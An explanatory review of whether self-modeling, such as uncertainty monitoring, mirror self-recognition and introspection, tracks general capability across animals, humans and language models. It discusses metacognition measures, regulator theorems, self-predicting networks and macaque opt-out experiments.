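# Does self-modeling come reliably with general capability across animals and machines?

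## What counts as self-modeling and what counts as general capability

Self-modeling means representing one's own body, knowledge, internal states or behavior in a way that can guide action or report. A monkey does this to some degree when it declines a memory test it would probably fail, and so does a person who says a name is on the tip of her tongue. General capability means success across many different kinds of tasks. Psychologists, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked whether a mind that is better at most things also represents itself better.

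People care about the answer partly because they use self-awareness as evidence for other things. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), psychologists long considered metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, a hallmark of human cognition. Others treat signs of self-awareness as signs of consciousness, or cite them when arguing that an animal deserves moral consideration. If self-modeling came reliably with general capability, a test of one could stand in for a test of the other. If it does not, a less capable system might model itself better than a very capable one.

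Consciousness is separate from how well a person's confidence tracks their accuracy, as two cases in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) show. A person with a vivid hallucination sees a target that is not there, answers wrongly and is sure of the answer. She does badly on any test that compares confidence with accuracy, yet her experience is conscious. Some patients with blindsight, who respond to things they do not report seeing, have a hunch that something is there and confidence that tracks their accuracy better than chance, but they acknowledge no visual experience.

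### Four capacities under one name

At least four capacities go by the name of self-modeling, and researchers test them in quite different ways.

Uncertainty monitoring means telling when one is likely to be right from when one is likely to be wrong. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes an experiment in which Balcomb and Gerken taught pairs of items to three-year-olds and then let them skip memory questions. When the children later had to answer the skipped questions, they did worse on them than on the questions they had accepted. Skipping a question is an example of an opt-out response, in which a subject declines a test, usually for a smaller but safer outcome.

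A chimpanzee recognizes its own body when it looks in a mirror and reaches for a spot of paint on its own brow, which is the behavior experimenters look for in the mark test. Reporting internal states is a different ability. Someone who cannot recall a country's capital, but says that she knows it and would pick it from a list, is reporting on the state of her memory. Such a report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because it depends on the state it describes. A man awaiting an operation may correctly report that he is nervous without introspecting, by inferring it from how anyone would feel. With language models, experimenters can plant a known concept in the model's internal activity and ask whether the model detects it, a method called concept injection.

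The remaining capacity is predicting one's own behavior, and people can be poor at it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, report an experiment in which participants studied each item until they were sure they would recall it on an upcoming test, then recalled 49% of the items.

A subject can have one of these capacities without another. In a study Proust summarizes, Paulus, Proust and Sodian taught animal-object pairs to children of about three and a half, tested them, and asked how sure they were on a scale of five smiley faces. The children did not choose more confident faces for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered correctly. They seem to have had some access to their own accuracy but no reliable way to report it. Lyons and Ghetti did not find this gap in children of three to five, whose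 opt-outs and spoken confidence followed parallel patterns, but they had first taught the children which words went with which feelings.

Nelson and Narens distinguish three predictions people make about their own memory: how easy an item will be to learn, whether they will still recall it later, and whether they know something they cannot recall at the moment. These predictions do not correlate highly with one another, so a single test does not justify treating a person's self-model as one thing, let alone a species'.

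### Monitoring, control and knowing that one knows

In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term metacognition, often defined as "cognition about cognition". Most later work uses Nelson and Narens's framework, which divides cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or perceiving, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, which updates the model, and control is the flow down, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

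A student preparing for an examination sets a target for how well she must know each item, studies one, judges how well she has learned it, and then either keeps studying it or moves to the next. An error in monitoring (judging what she has learned) therefore leads to an error in control (deciding whether to keep studying). The participants who recalled 49% stopped too early because they believed they had finished. One possible cause is that a judgment made right after study draws on short-term memory, where the item is still fresh, while the examination will draw on long-term memory. Nelson and Narens mention preliminary results in which a short delay before the judgment made it more accurate.

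They also propose studying introspection as an instrument maker would study a telescope, by examining both its valid output and its distortions. On this view, even inaccurate monitoring matters, because the system acts on it.

There is more disagreement about what the monitoring consists of. Procedural metacognition works through feelings of knowing, uncertainty or confidence. On Proust's account, these feelings come from cues in the processing itself, such as how quickly an answer arrives or how many rival answers come to mind. The subject is unaware of the cues but experiences the feeling, which guides the decision. This does not require a concept of memory or knowledge. The cues can also mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, people reasoning in a hurry overlook relevant aspects of a problem, and the ease of their responses gives them an illusion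 of being correct.

Declarative metacognition also requires a subject to have the concept of knowing and apply it to itself, as in the thought "I do not know this". By Proust's account, children become able to think about mental states in this way at around five, well after they begin to skip hard questions sensibly. Bernard, Proust and Clément found no correlation in three-year-olds between opting out sensibly and passing false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that a person can believe something untrue.

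Some researchers doubt that procedural metacognition deserves the name metacognition. The psychologist Josef Perner, whose argument Subias and colleagues discuss, distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. An animal that avoids hard tests may be uncertain, and behave accordingly, without knowing that it is uncertain. Proust replies that defining metacognition as thought about thought settles the question by definition. In procedural metacognition, information about the subject's own processing guides its actions. That is enough to count as self-modeling, but it is not evidence that the subject thinks of itself as having a mind.

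### How researchers estimate general capability

The estimate of general capability in people rests on a pattern that Charles Spearman observed in 1904: those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores, reduces this pattern to a general factor, *g*, on which each person has a score. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, estimate that *g* accounts for around 40% of the variance in test performance. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that *g* is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait. Researchers can still ask whether people with high scores monitor themselves well, but the objection matters to whether intelligence *produces* a self-model,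 because there may be no single trait that could produce one.

Researchers study general capability in animals in two separate ways. Within a species, they give many individuals the same battery of tests. In mice, a general factor explains 30 to 40% of the variance, according to Burkart and colleagues. Song sparrows are an exception among the birds tested so far, as *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* cites work that found two factors in them. Between species, researchers look for a factor that would separate cleverer species from less clever ones, which Burkart and colleagues call *G*, with a capital letter. These comparisons often use brain measures in place of test scores. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a study in which MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best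 predicted success. But Chappell notes in *Bird brains* (2016) that birds matched primates with much larger brains on a similar task. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* calls it highly controversial whether brain size predicts cognitive ability, and two tasks test only a small part of what an animal can do.

Language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers, correlate even more strongly than human test scores do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a share of 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. In a four-benchmark analysis by period, the share fell from 92% to 64% once models specialized for reasoning appeared, though the last period included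 only four models.

These figures look like *g* but may reflect something else. Developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones, and Krakauer points out that this alone inflates the correlations, since early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often a proxy for model size. Human populations have neither this succession of improved versions nor an equivalent of the scaling laws that tie a model's performance to its size.

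No common scale joins people, animals and models. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, explain that *g* describes how scores vary within a population, and that ability scores from one population do not carry over to another even when both take the same battery. AI systems have no natural population to begin with. Their own alternative is to plot an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the task and to define capability as the area under the curve,

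Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*,

where ψ(*h*) is average success at difficulty *h*. An agent is then *general* to the extent that it solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. The measure needs no population, but it does need a scale of difficulty, and nobody has one that covers both a rhesus monkey's memory test and a language model's physics examination.

### What "comes reliably with" could mean

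Without a common scale, the claim that self-modeling comes reliably with general capability breaks up into several claims.

Self-modeling could correlate with general capability within a species, so that people who score higher on intelligence tests also judge their own answers better. It could also correlate across species, with each data point being a species, such as chimpanzees or crows or wrasses, rather than an individual. These two correlations can differ completely. Almost every healthy adult recognizes herself in a mirror, so mirror recognition cannot correlate much with intelligence among adults, even if it closely follows capability across species. Comparisons across species also have few data points, which are not independent because species are related, and a test designed for a primate's eyes and hands may underrate animals that lack them.

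A correlation between self-knowledge and benchmark scores across models is hard to interpret because it depends partly on what developers chose to train. Some train their models to state their confidence well, and others don't. Later models also tend to be better at most things, so self-knowledge and benchmark scores may rise together only because both improve over time. A better comparison is between models that differ only in scale.

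The claim that general capability is necessary or sufficient for self-modeling is stronger than the claim that the two are correlated. If general capability is sufficient, every highly capable mind has a self-model, and one clear exception refutes the claim. If it is necessary, no mind of low capability has a self-model, and a single counterexample, such as a small fish, could refute the claim. A correlation can hold despite exceptions of both kinds. In practice, exceptions are hard to establish because a subject can fail a test through lack of interest, poor eyesight or inadequate instructions, and can pass it without using a self-model.

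### Calibration, sensitivity and efficiency

Uncertainty monitoring has the best-developed mathematics of the four capacities. Suppose two subjects each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and mark every answer as confident or unsure.

| | Confident, correct | Confident, wrong | Unsure, correct | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 60 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Subject B | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |

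Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. In Fleming and Lau's example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if her average forecast is a 60% chance of rain and it rains on 60% of days. By this overall standard, B is perfectly calibrated, with 70 confident answers out of 100 and 70 correct ones. A is slightly underconfident, with only 65 confident answers.

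Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a subject's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. Suppose subjects A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A is confident on 60 of its 70 correct answers (86%) and 5 of its 30 wrong ones (17%), while B is confident on 70% of each. A's confident answers are right 92% of the time, and its unsure ones 29%. B's answers are right 70% of the time whether it is confident or not, so its confidence carries no information about which answers to trust. A subject can also have perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical subject who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one.

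Sensitivity is closer to what self-modeling means, but it rises with skill at the task. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions under noise, measures skill by *d*′, the distance between the internal evidence that two kinds of stimulus produce, in units of the noise. For a choice between two stimuli, *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. A subject who is right 70% of the time on both stimuli has a *d*′ of *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.30), or about 1.05. At a *d*′ of zero, every correct answer is due to chance, so no subject could tell its correct answers from its errors. As *d*′ grows, correct answers rest on stronger evidence than errors do, and confidence separates them more easily. A more capable subject will therefore look more self-aware on a raw measure of sensitivity even if it monitors itself no better.

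The usual correction is meta-*d*′, the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real *d*′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means that the subject's confidence ratings used all the evidence behind its decisions, and 0.7 means that they used 70% of it.

The two subjects show why the M-ratio needs careful interpretation. If their 100 questions were two-way choices of equal difficulty, with no bias toward either option, B's M-ratio would be zero and A's would be about 3. An ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1.05 who was confident on 17% of its errors could be confident on only about 39% of its correct answers, but A was confident on 86%. Servajean and Servajean note that values above 1 can arise when more information comes in between the answer and the rating. In a quiz, it is more likely that A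 knew some answers and guessed at others. Fleming and Lau's method assumes roughly constant difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard questions can make a subject's self-monitoring look far better than it is.

The same problem affects a famous claim about ability and self-knowledge. Kruger and Dunning found that the worst performers on several tests misjudged their own performance the most, and concluded that incompetence leaves people unable to notice it. But they had only one overall rating from each person, and Fleming and Lau point out that a single rating cannot separate people's general tendency to overrate themselves from an inability to tell their good answers from their bad ones.

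The M-ratio is also imperfect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large sets of human data. All of them fell, as they should, when he deliberately corrupted some of the confidence ratings. But many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent scores when the same people were tested in another session. Unreliable scores weaken any correlation a study observes between metacognition and intelligence, so a study that finds no relation may have missed a real one.

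## Why greater capability might, or might not, bring a self-model

Unreliable measures can hide a link between self-modeling and general capability, so it helps to consider other reasons why a link is or isn't likely. The main arguments for a link are based on a capable mind's need to control things, act under uncertainty and deal with other minds. The main arguments against it are that a self-model can be narrow and that a mind can often manage without one.

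### Controlling a system and modeling it

The control argument runs as follows. Controlling something well requires a model of it, a capable agent has to control itself among other things, and so a capable agent needs a model of itself. Its first premise comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator that responds to each state *s* of a system with an action *r*. The state and the action together produce an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it keeps the outcomes as constant as possible, which means minimizing their entropy,

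H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

a quantity that is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes less varied by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common, so it would not be optimal. It can therefore keep just one action for each state without changing the outcome.

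Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this mapping from states to actions. A greenhouse controller that heats when the air is cold and opens a vent when it is hot would qualify, though it predicts nothing. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copied its input would also qualify, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. The theorem also allows for regulators that are not models and perform equally well, but these are needlessly complicated.

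The argument has a bigger gap when applied to self-modeling, because the controller models the greenhouse and not itself. Conant and Ashby likewise concluded that the brain must model its *environment*. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, supply the missing premise that the brain also controls itself. To move an arm accurately, it relies on a body schema, a simplified model of how the body is arranged, and people move an arm badly when it is numb and out of sight. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain controls its attention with a similar model, the attention schema. But they argue that such models are useful, not that they are necessary. A brain could instead learn to move an arm by trying out muscle forces and repeating the ones that worked.

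Self-regulation does not guarantee a self-model either. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Even when a system regulates its own internal state, these beliefs are about the environment. They can also be so trivial that a doorstop meets the definition.

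Newer theorems connect models with general capability more directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* subgoals. They showed that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

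√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ is how far the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. If an agent manages sequences of up to 101 subgoals at least half as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal a 50% probability to within 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any such model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

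These are still models of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, an essay on further theorems of this kind, argues that an agent also needs a good self-model to predict the results of its actions well. But it concedes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its tasks never test. A chess program has to represent what its moves do to the board, but it can play superbly without representing how it chooses them. Theorists have even described an ideal general agent, AIXI, that has no place for itself in its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI treats its environment as something it acts on from outside.

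The control argument therefore supports a self-model of whatever an agent has to control in itself, and the need for one may depend more on the agent's body than on its intelligence. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that planned with a learned model of their own movements against a baseline that learned the task directly. The self-model helped more when a robot had more independent ways to move (R² = 0.90).

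### Knowing when to decline

According to the selection argument, a mind that knows its limits makes fewer costly mistakes, so evolution or training should favor it. Suppose an animal gains 1 for a correct choice, loses *c* for a wrong one and gets a sure reward *s* for declining. It should attempt a test only if its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than

(*s* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, the threshold is 60%. Suppose the animal is right on 95% of easy tests and 50% of hard ones, and faces both equally often. Attempting everything earns it an average of 0.45 per test. Declining only the hard tests earns it 0.55, so uncertainty monitoring gains it 0.1 per test.

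The reward for telling hard tests from easy ones can vanish as an animal becomes more capable. If its accuracy on hard tests rises to 70%, it should attempt every test, so telling them apart no longer helps. The reward depends just as much on the payoffs for right and wrong answers. If an examination gives no marks for a blank and takes none off for a wrong answer, guessing is better than leaving a blank at any accuracy above zero. A language model trained on such examinations is therefore never rewarded for declining to answer. Sometimes an animal may even benefit from overrating its own strength, as when rivals back down.

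Capable agents may keep meeting problems at the edge of their ability if they take on harder tasks, as a person who changes jobs might. But a species settled in a stable niche need not take on harder tasks. If the argument is right, uncertainty monitoring should appear wherever mistakes have serious consequences and an agent can decline or look for more information. These conditions may be as common among small-brained animals as among large-brained ones.

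### Mindreading turned on oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own minds by applying mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and want, to themselves. On his view, this ability evolved for dealing with others. People use it to interpret others' behavior and circumstances, and they can also use it to interpret their own behavior, mental images and inner speech. A man who notices that he has put off calling his brother for a week may conclude that he is still angry with him. Carruthers holds that people know their own judgments and decisions only through such interpretation, even when the knowledge feels direct.

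If Carruthers is right, a mind that becomes capable enough to understand others needs little more to understand itself. But some self-monitoring seems to come without mindreading. In three-year-olds, for instance, sensibly opting out of hard tests did not correlate with success on false-belief tasks. Carruthers can answer that declining a hard test does not require representing a mental state, but then his argument covers only self-knowledge that uses concepts such as *knowing* and *wanting*, and does not explain uncertainty monitoring.

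Predicting other agents can also require a self-model. Saurous, Sacramento and Agüera y Arcas (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent's rivals and partners form beliefs about it. To predict them, the agent has to account for what they expect it to do, and so has to model itself as part of the environment. This gives socially skilled agents a reason to model themselves, but a solitary agent could be highly capable without a self-model.

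### Training networks to predict themselves

Experimenters can build a self-model into a small neural network and see what changes. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, classify small photographs or judge whether film reviews were favorable. Some networks also had to predict the activity of their own hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Training minimized

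L = *w*<sub>c</sub>L<sub>c</sub> + (*w*<sub>s</sub>/*n*)(*â* − *a*)²,

where L<sub>c</sub> is the error on the main task, *a* is the activity of the *n* hidden units, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and the two weights set the importance of each job. A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activity better or by making that activity easier to predict.

The self-predicting networks became simpler. The connection weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they scored lower on the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Their task accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews. The smallest digit networks largely failed to learn the digits when self-prediction was weighted heavily. Self-modeling may therefore use limited capacity that is needed for other work,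 in which case larger systems would have more room for it.

Premakumar and colleagues suggested that a network that is easier for itself to predict should also be easier for others to predict. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested this in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), using networks that classified images with attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of an image more influence than others. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention. A "receiver" network then learned to tell genuine records of a "sender" network's attention from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

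| | Sender predicts itself | Sender does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver predicts itself** | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| **Receiver does not** | 70.6% | 52.8% |

Self-prediction improved a receiver's judgment of others, which supports the idea of shared machinery, but it had a larger effect on how easily senders could be judged. Self-modeling also helped with understanding others, which fits Gordon Gallup's inference that animals that recognize themselves in mirrors understand other minds, whereas Carruthers's argument needs understanding others to help with self-modeling. Self-prediction made no significant difference to how well the networks classified images. In both experiments the researchers deliberately trained the networks to model themselves, so neither shows that a self-model would arise as a network became more capable.

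### Different self-models for different lives

A self-model might instead be a set of specialized tools. Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, describes each tool by the sense that supplies the information, the feature of the body or action it represents, and the kind of behavior it serves. He proposes five candidate modules:

- body size, for judging whether one can fit through a gap
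- body weight, for judging whether a support will hold or whether one's own weight is in the way
- control over one's actions and their effects
- one's own appearance
- one's own signals, such as a scent or a call

On Khvatov's account, a species would have the modules it needs for its senses and way of life. An animal that squeezes through crevices needs to represent its width, and an animal that relies on smell may recognize its own scent but ignore a mirror. Khvatov also distinguishes three levels of self-representation: using one's body implicitly in movement, taking one's body or actions into account before acting, and reflecting on oneself as an object of thought. He expects species to show uneven mixtures of these levels, which he does not treat as an evolutionary ladder.

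Specialized self-models could still share a common factor, as people's scores on different mental tests do. Khvatov calls the five modules provisional and considers the evidence strongest for size and weight. None of the modules concerns uncertainty about one's own memory or perception, so general capability could bring the ability to monitor that uncertainty even if bodily self-models depend on each species' way of life.

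### Rules that replace a self-model

An animal that always chooses the widest gap will usually fit through it without needing to represent its own width. Khvatov lists this among the explanations an experimenter must exclude, along with past rewards, a habit of choosing one side and correction after a failed attempt. If such rules take little computation and work well, a mind can become more capable by collecting more of them without modeling itself.

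Even a system that has a self-model may gain little from it. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, had an artificial system of 24 components disable parts of itself, record the effects and learn to predict the effects of changes it had not tried. As the number of pairs it tried rose from 4 to 56, its average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When it then chose how to reconfigure itself, its choices fell short of the best option by an average of 0.26 using the self-model, compared with 0.38 choosing at random. But the self-model did not do significantly better than a simple rule that added up the recorded effects of each component alone.

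The rule failed when components were redundant, so that losing either one did little harm but losing both did a lot. In those cases, choices made with the self-model were almost perfect. A self-model is worth having when conditions change or facts about oneself combine in unfamiliar ways, because a rule works only in the conditions it fits. Experimenters can therefore test for a self-model by making the usual cue unreliable, for instance by making the widest gap too low to pass through.

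### Knowing one's kind

A system can also learn a lot about minds like its own without learning about itself. Suppose 80% of people choose a small sum of money over a gamble. If everyone who knows this predicts "I will take the sum", 80% of them will be right, though none of them used any information about themselves. A capable reader of psychology could predict her own behavior quite well this way, and so could a language model trained on many descriptions of language models.

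A defender of the link can say that a capable system would notice where it differs from others of its type and correct its predictions. To do so, it needs a record of its own behavior or access to its own states, and intelligence alone provides neither. The test is whether the system has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioral evidence would lack. In the example, the 20% who gamble are the people to study. If they predict their choice better than an informed stranger could, they know something specific to themselves.

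### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Across species | Across people | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Richer self-models in species with more complex bodies to control | Better models of body and attention in people who control them well | Better world models with capability; self-models only where tasks depend on them |
| Selection | Uncertainty monitoring wherever errors are costly and declining is possible | Best monitoring where mistakes have cost a person most | Monitoring depends on whether training penalizes wrong guesses |
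| Shared machinery | Conceptual self-knowledge only in species that read minds | Good readers of others are good readers of themselves | Models that predict other agents well also predict themselves well |
| Modularity | Uneven profiles, with no single ranking of species | Weak correlations between kinds of self-knowledge | Success on one self-modeling test is a poor guide to the next |
| Simple rules | Small-brained species pass some tests, and many species fail once the cue is gone | Misleading cues, such as ease, distort confidence | Apparent self-knowledge drops when surface cues are removed |
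| Theory of one's kind | Little to predict, since few if any animals have such a theory | People know common biases but miss their own | Self-descriptions improve with capability, without privileged access |

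## Testing an animal's uncertainty without words, and the rival explanations

A person who is unsure of an answer can say so. An animal can't, so experimenters offer it an action that pays off only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, such as skipping a question. They have done much of this work with rhesus macaques, usually after long training on a computer. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, lists four criteria that an experiment on metacognition must meet:

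1. The animal does something that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as picking out a picture it saw earlier.
2. Its performance varies, so there are errors for it to foresee.
3. It also does something from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or control, such as declining the test.
4. The experimenter checks that the two behaviors go together, for instance that the animal would have failed the tests it declines.

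An animal that meets all four criteria regulates its behavior sensibly, but it could do so through more than one mechanism. Most of the dispute about macaques is over which mechanism they use.

### The main designs

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues developed opt-out tests of perception. Carruthers and Williams (2019) describe the usual form in *Comparative Metacognition*. A macaque judges, for example, whether a patch on a screen is dense or sparse in pixels. A right answer earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a time-out before the next trial. The monkey can instead opt out by choosing a third symbol, which takes it straight to the next trial. Most macaques choose this symbol more often as the judgment gets harder.

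Smith's group also offered the third symbol in a memory test. Two monkeys saw a list of four random polygons and then judged whether another polygon had been on it. Like people, they remembered the first and last items better than the middle ones, and they declined the middle ones more often. A polygon's appearance didn't show where it had been in the list, so the monkeys were not simply avoiding tests that looked hard. But one monkey, Baker, also kept declining polygons that had not been on the list, although he usually judged those correctly. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on these trials, because a monkey that declines whenever it hesitates would behave this way.

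Hampton's 2001 experiment came to be considered the gold standard, according to Crystal (2019) in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*. A monkey studied a picture. After a delay, but before seeing the memory test, it chose whether to take the test or decline it. If it took the test, it had to find the studied picture among others, and it got a favorite food if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. If it declined, it always got a less preferred food. On some trials it had to take the test.

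Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine at once, and had to touch the one it had seen before. Before learning whether it was right, it bet tokens, which it could exchange for food, by choosing one of two icons. The risky icon won three tokens after a right answer and lost three after a wrong one. The safe icon won one token either way. The risky icon therefore earned more on average only when the chance of being right was above two thirds. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

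The tubes task needs much less training. Call and Carpenter devised it for apes and children, and Hampton, Zivin and Murray gave it to rhesus monkeys in 2004. An experimenter hides food in one of four opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the monkey and sometimes out of its sight. The monkey may choose only one tube, but it can first bend down and look through them. The monkeys tended to look first when they had not seen where the food went, and to choose at once when they had.

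### The chosen-forced advantage

In designs like Hampton's, the main measure is the chosen-forced advantage, which is the monkey's accuracy on tests it chose to take minus its accuracy on tests it had to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On forced tests it will be right 60% + 40% × ¼ = 70% of the time. The table shows what happens over 100 trials if the monkey can decline tests.

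| | Tests taken | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Declines three quarters of the forgotten trials | 70 | 62.5 | 89% |
| Declines 30 trials at random | 70 | 49 | 70% |

The monkey that declines forgotten trials has an advantage of 19 percentage points, while the monkey that declines just as often but at random has none.

A monkey could also gain an advantage by timing the delay. Suppose it remembers 80% of pictures after a short delay and 40% after a long one, and its accuracy on forced tests is 85% and 55%, or 70% overall. If it declines every test after a long delay, it will be right on 85% of the tests it takes, an advantage of 15 points based only on the length of the delay. Experimenters can rule this out by comparing chosen and forced tests after the same delay. Crystal reproduces data from one of Hampton's monkeys in which the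 advantage was clearest at the longer delays, where the memory test was harder.

Hampton also manipulated memory directly. When he showed no picture to remember, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, tested monkeys on which of two images had appeared earlier in a list. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. They made more errors and declined more tests when the two images had been close together in the list.

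The size of the advantage is a poor way to rank animals. If a monkey remembered 95% of the pictures and declined three quarters of the forgotten trials, as in the table, its accuracy would rise from about 96% to 99%, an advantage of less than 3 points, even though it monitored its memory just as well as the more forgetful monkey.

### Private and public cues

Hampton separates private mechanisms, which rely on an animal's privileged access to its own cognitive states, from public ones, which rely on information an observer could also use. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can do it for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can both judge about equally well from your training and the child's age.

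Three public mechanisms could make a macaque look as if it were monitoring itself. It could learn that certain stimuli or conditions, such as medium densities or long delays, rarely lead to rewards. It could notice its own hesitation, which an observer could also see. Or it could decline hard trials because no other response is strong enough to compete with declining. Hampton judged how well each mechanism could explain the results of the main experimental designs.

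| Design | Cues in the task | The animal's own hesitation | Competition between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of a density judgment | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Betting after an answer | No | Possible | No |
| Choosing before a memory test | No | Unlikely | No |

Hampton considers hesitation an unlikely explanation of his results because the monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw anything to hesitate over. He does allow that a monkey might have recognized, perhaps from its posture or arousal, when it was inattentive, and learned to decline the test at those times. That would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture makes the monkey attentive.

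### Learned associations

An animal that has often gone unrewarded with middling densities may simply learn to press the third symbol when it sees a middling density. If so, it should have to learn from scratch in a new task. But the monkeys that Kornell and colleagues trained to bet on perceptual tests also bet sensibly on a memory test, where associations with the old stimuli couldn't help them.

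Experimenters have also withheld the feedback that such learning would need. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave humans and monkeys a series of quite different tasks, with feedback only after whole blocks of trials and in a rearranged order. The monkeys could not tell which answer had earned which reward, yet both species still declined the hardest trials.

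These results count against an association between particular stimuli and the decline response. They are weaker evidence against a model that Smith and other colleagues published in 2008 to show how much a simple mechanism could do. In this model, every response has a strength and the animal makes the strongest one. The strength of answering "sparse" or "dense" falls off as

e<sup>−*kd*</sup>,

where *d* is the distance between the density the animal perceives and a typical sparse or dense patch, and *k* sets how fast the strength falls. The decline response has the same strength whatever the stimulus, perhaps because it sometimes brings a reward.

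Suppose densities run from 0 to 10, with typical patches at the two ends and the boundary at 5. If *k* is 0.3 and the decline response has a strength of 0.3, the animal declines whenever it perceives a density between about 4 and 6. Perception is noisy, so a patch with a true density of 4.5 may look like a 3 on one trial and a 5 on another. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, the animal is right about such patches 63% of the time when it has to answer and 70% of the time when it chooses to. It declines hard trials more often and shows a chosen-forced advantage even among identical patches, although nothing in the model represents uncertainty.

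Crystal argues that the same model accounts for Hampton's results, including those from the trials without a picture, and for the results with delayed feedback, if a fading memory replaces the perceived density. Le Pelley reached a similar conclusion in 2012 with simulations based on basic principles of associative learning, which reproduced the patterns in Hampton's data and those of Couchman and colleagues. Crystal's point is that a result is not evidence of metacognition if a model without metacognition can produce it. He does not claim that these models describe how monkeys work. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) countered that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly.

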